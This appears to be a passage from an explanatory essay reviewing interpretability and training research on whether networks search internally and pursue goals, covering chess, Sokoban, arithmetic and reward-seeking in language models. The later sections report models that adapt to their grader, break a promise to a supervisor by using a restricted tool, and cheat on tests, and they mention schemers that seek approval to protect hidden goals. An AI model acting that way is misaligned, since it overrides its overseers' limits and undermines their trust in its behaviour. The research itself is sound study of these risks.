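Vendrov gives AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, as an example of skill without search. It very likely does not compare many possibilities before it acts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for playing chess and other games, considers tens of thousands of positions before a move. Its policy network, which suggests moves before that search begins, was harder to classify. Vendrov expected that the network itself did not search, but noted that it had learned by imitating the results of a search.

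### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined a network of this type in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The network is a transformer that processes each square of the board separately, so researchers can alter what it computes about one square and see how its choice of move changes. In certain positions, the squares involved in later moves had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move. Some components carried information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves. In positions where the network had found a single best line, a simple classifier reading the network's activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

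This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but it does not show that the network compares several lines and picks the best. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that the chess study did not investigate a wider capacity to plan. The chess study also did not identify a represented goal. The look-ahead can be explained without a description-length penalty, since predicting what a search would find directly helps a network imitate that search's choices.

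### Planning in Sokoban

More detailed evidence for internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad move can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. It was trained by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. The network has three layers and repeats its computation three times before each move.

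The researchers looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". Each of the smallest probes had only 160 parameters and used only the activity for one square. They did far better than probes applied to the board itself, so the network must have already computed much of this information.

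The predictions for all the squares together form a plan. Bush and colleagues found that these plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several parts growing at once. In some levels, the network first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the plans improved during the 15 extra rounds of computation.

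To test whether the plans controlled the moves, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that its plan used the long route. They did this for 200 levels of each type and repeated the test with random changes of similar size.

| Layer altered | Player took the long route | Same, after random changes | Box took the long route | Same, after random changes |
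|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans therefore influence the network's behaviour. They also appeared during training at about the time the network began to solve more levels when given extra computation time.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a similar Sokoban network and found a mechanism behind such plans. Certain parts of the network's memory each stand for one direction, and high activity at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The learned weights extend this activity to the next square along the route, so they encode part of a model of how moves change the board. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, leaving room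 for another route to develop. This is a form of backtracking, a standard technique in search algorithms.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports finding plans in the network that predicted the player's moves about 50 steps ahead. The player sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute before committing itself. The researchers showed that training encouraged this. A heavy penalty on running time would have discouraged the pacing.

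These networks search internally in a fairly strong sense, since they form routes, reject some and replace them with others. There is less evidence that they represent a goal. The targets are visible on the board, so the network can start a route from each one without storing an objective, just as the path-finder receives the exit as part of the maze plan. Bush and colleagues found that the network could still plan in levels with extra boxes and targets, or with walls that appeared and disappeared, but the task was the same in all these levels.

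Training rewarded progress in the game, not a short description of the network, but the network's design shortened its description by applying the same weights to every square and in every round of computation. A set of weights that connects 32 channels to 32 others over a 3-by-3 block has 9,216 numbers, whereas separate sets for all 64 squares would need about 590,000. Once the network has learned to extend a route by one square, it can do so anywhere on the board and as often as time allows. All the squares work in parallel, which makes this type of search much less demanding than Vendrov's argument would suggest. The experiments do not show whether a network without shared weights would search as readily, although Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban player with a different architecture, a ResNet.

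### Heuristics for arithmetic

Arithmetic seems an ideal task for a short program, since a few lines of code can add numbers of any size. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how several language models do it. They located the parts of each model that had the greatest effect on its answers, then examined individual neurons within them. Many neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and made the matching answers more likely. For 47 + 35, for example, one neuron might favour answers in the eighties and another might favour answers that end in 2, so together they would point to 82.

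The researchers concluded that a combination of such heuristics explained most of the models' accuracy. This combination is neither a table of memorised sums nor the method children learn at school. It is not search either, because it does not propose answers and check them, and it requires no represented goal. The models were trained to predict text, with no penalty on the length of their arithmetic method, and the method they learned is much longer than the standard one. This fits Vendrov's view of what training produces when storage carries no penalty and the number of steps is limited.

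### A grader as the objective

The chess and Sokoban studies each found computation about future moves in a single game. A goal-directed program would pursue an objective in many situations. Researchers can look for such a program in language models, which companies often train by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with an automated grader that scores each answer. A model could learn a separate method for each kind of task, or it could learn to work out what the grader scores highly and produce that.

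*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that merely does things that earn reward doesn't qualify. The two kinds of model behave identically when the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

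They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as papers and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded one style of code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then measured

grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader rewards it − how often it uses the same style when the grader rewards the alternative.

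The users always prefer whatever the grader does not, so a positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. Comparing two copies also helps rule out that the documents simply primed the model to use one style.

The researchers applied this test to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

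In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then turned out to need the tool to complete its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they had described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

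Redwood Research trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests, and this version also showed a larger gap. On one coding style, its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, explains that cheating and reward-seeking can occur separately. For example, a model might always mark difficult tests to be skipped, out of habit, without representing a grader.

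Of the studies of trained networks, this one comes closest to finding an objective that a model pursues across different situations. But its evidence is behavioural, so it does not show whether the model compares plans internally. The definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and a schemer that seeks approval to protect another goal. Extra training cases may remove neither, since both can adapt to the grader in the new cases. Højmark and colleagues add that reward-seeking may depend on context, so a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

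The trend did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This kind of reinforcement learning alone is therefore not enough to produce reward-seeking, and the amount or variety of training may matter.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

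Researchers have begun to describe mathematically how reinforcement learning spreads such tendencies. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If each training step makes an answer more likely in proportion to its reward, the equation takes the form

change in a trait's share of answers = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

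Suppose 30% of a model's answers include reasoning about the grader, and these earn an average reward of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the rest. The average reward over all answers is 0.66 and the covariance between this trait and reward is 0.042, so the trait's share rises by 0.042/0.66, or about 6.4 percentage points. The trait need not cause the higher reward. In a simulation where reward depended only on the quality of an action, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became less common.

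Description length does not appear in this equation. A trait that takes ten bits to describe spreads no faster than one that takes 10,000 if both have the same covariance with reward. Varied training tasks can still favour general strategies, because training can reinforce them more often. If training is split equally among 100 kinds of task, a trick that works for only one kind can be reinforced during 1% of the training, while a strategy that works for all of them can be reinforced throughout.

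In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a more detailed framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Hubinger and colleagues' diversity model similarly suggests that more varied training favours internal search, and it also has no length penalty.

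*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion about reward-seeking with a simpler model, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers to new tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. One commenter suggested adding a penalty for each skill the network learns, which would act much like a length penalty. Reward-seeking would then gain a further advantage if it replaced many separate skills, as the path-finder replaced a table of routes, but it would lose some of its advantage if the network still had to learn all those skills to satisfy the grader.
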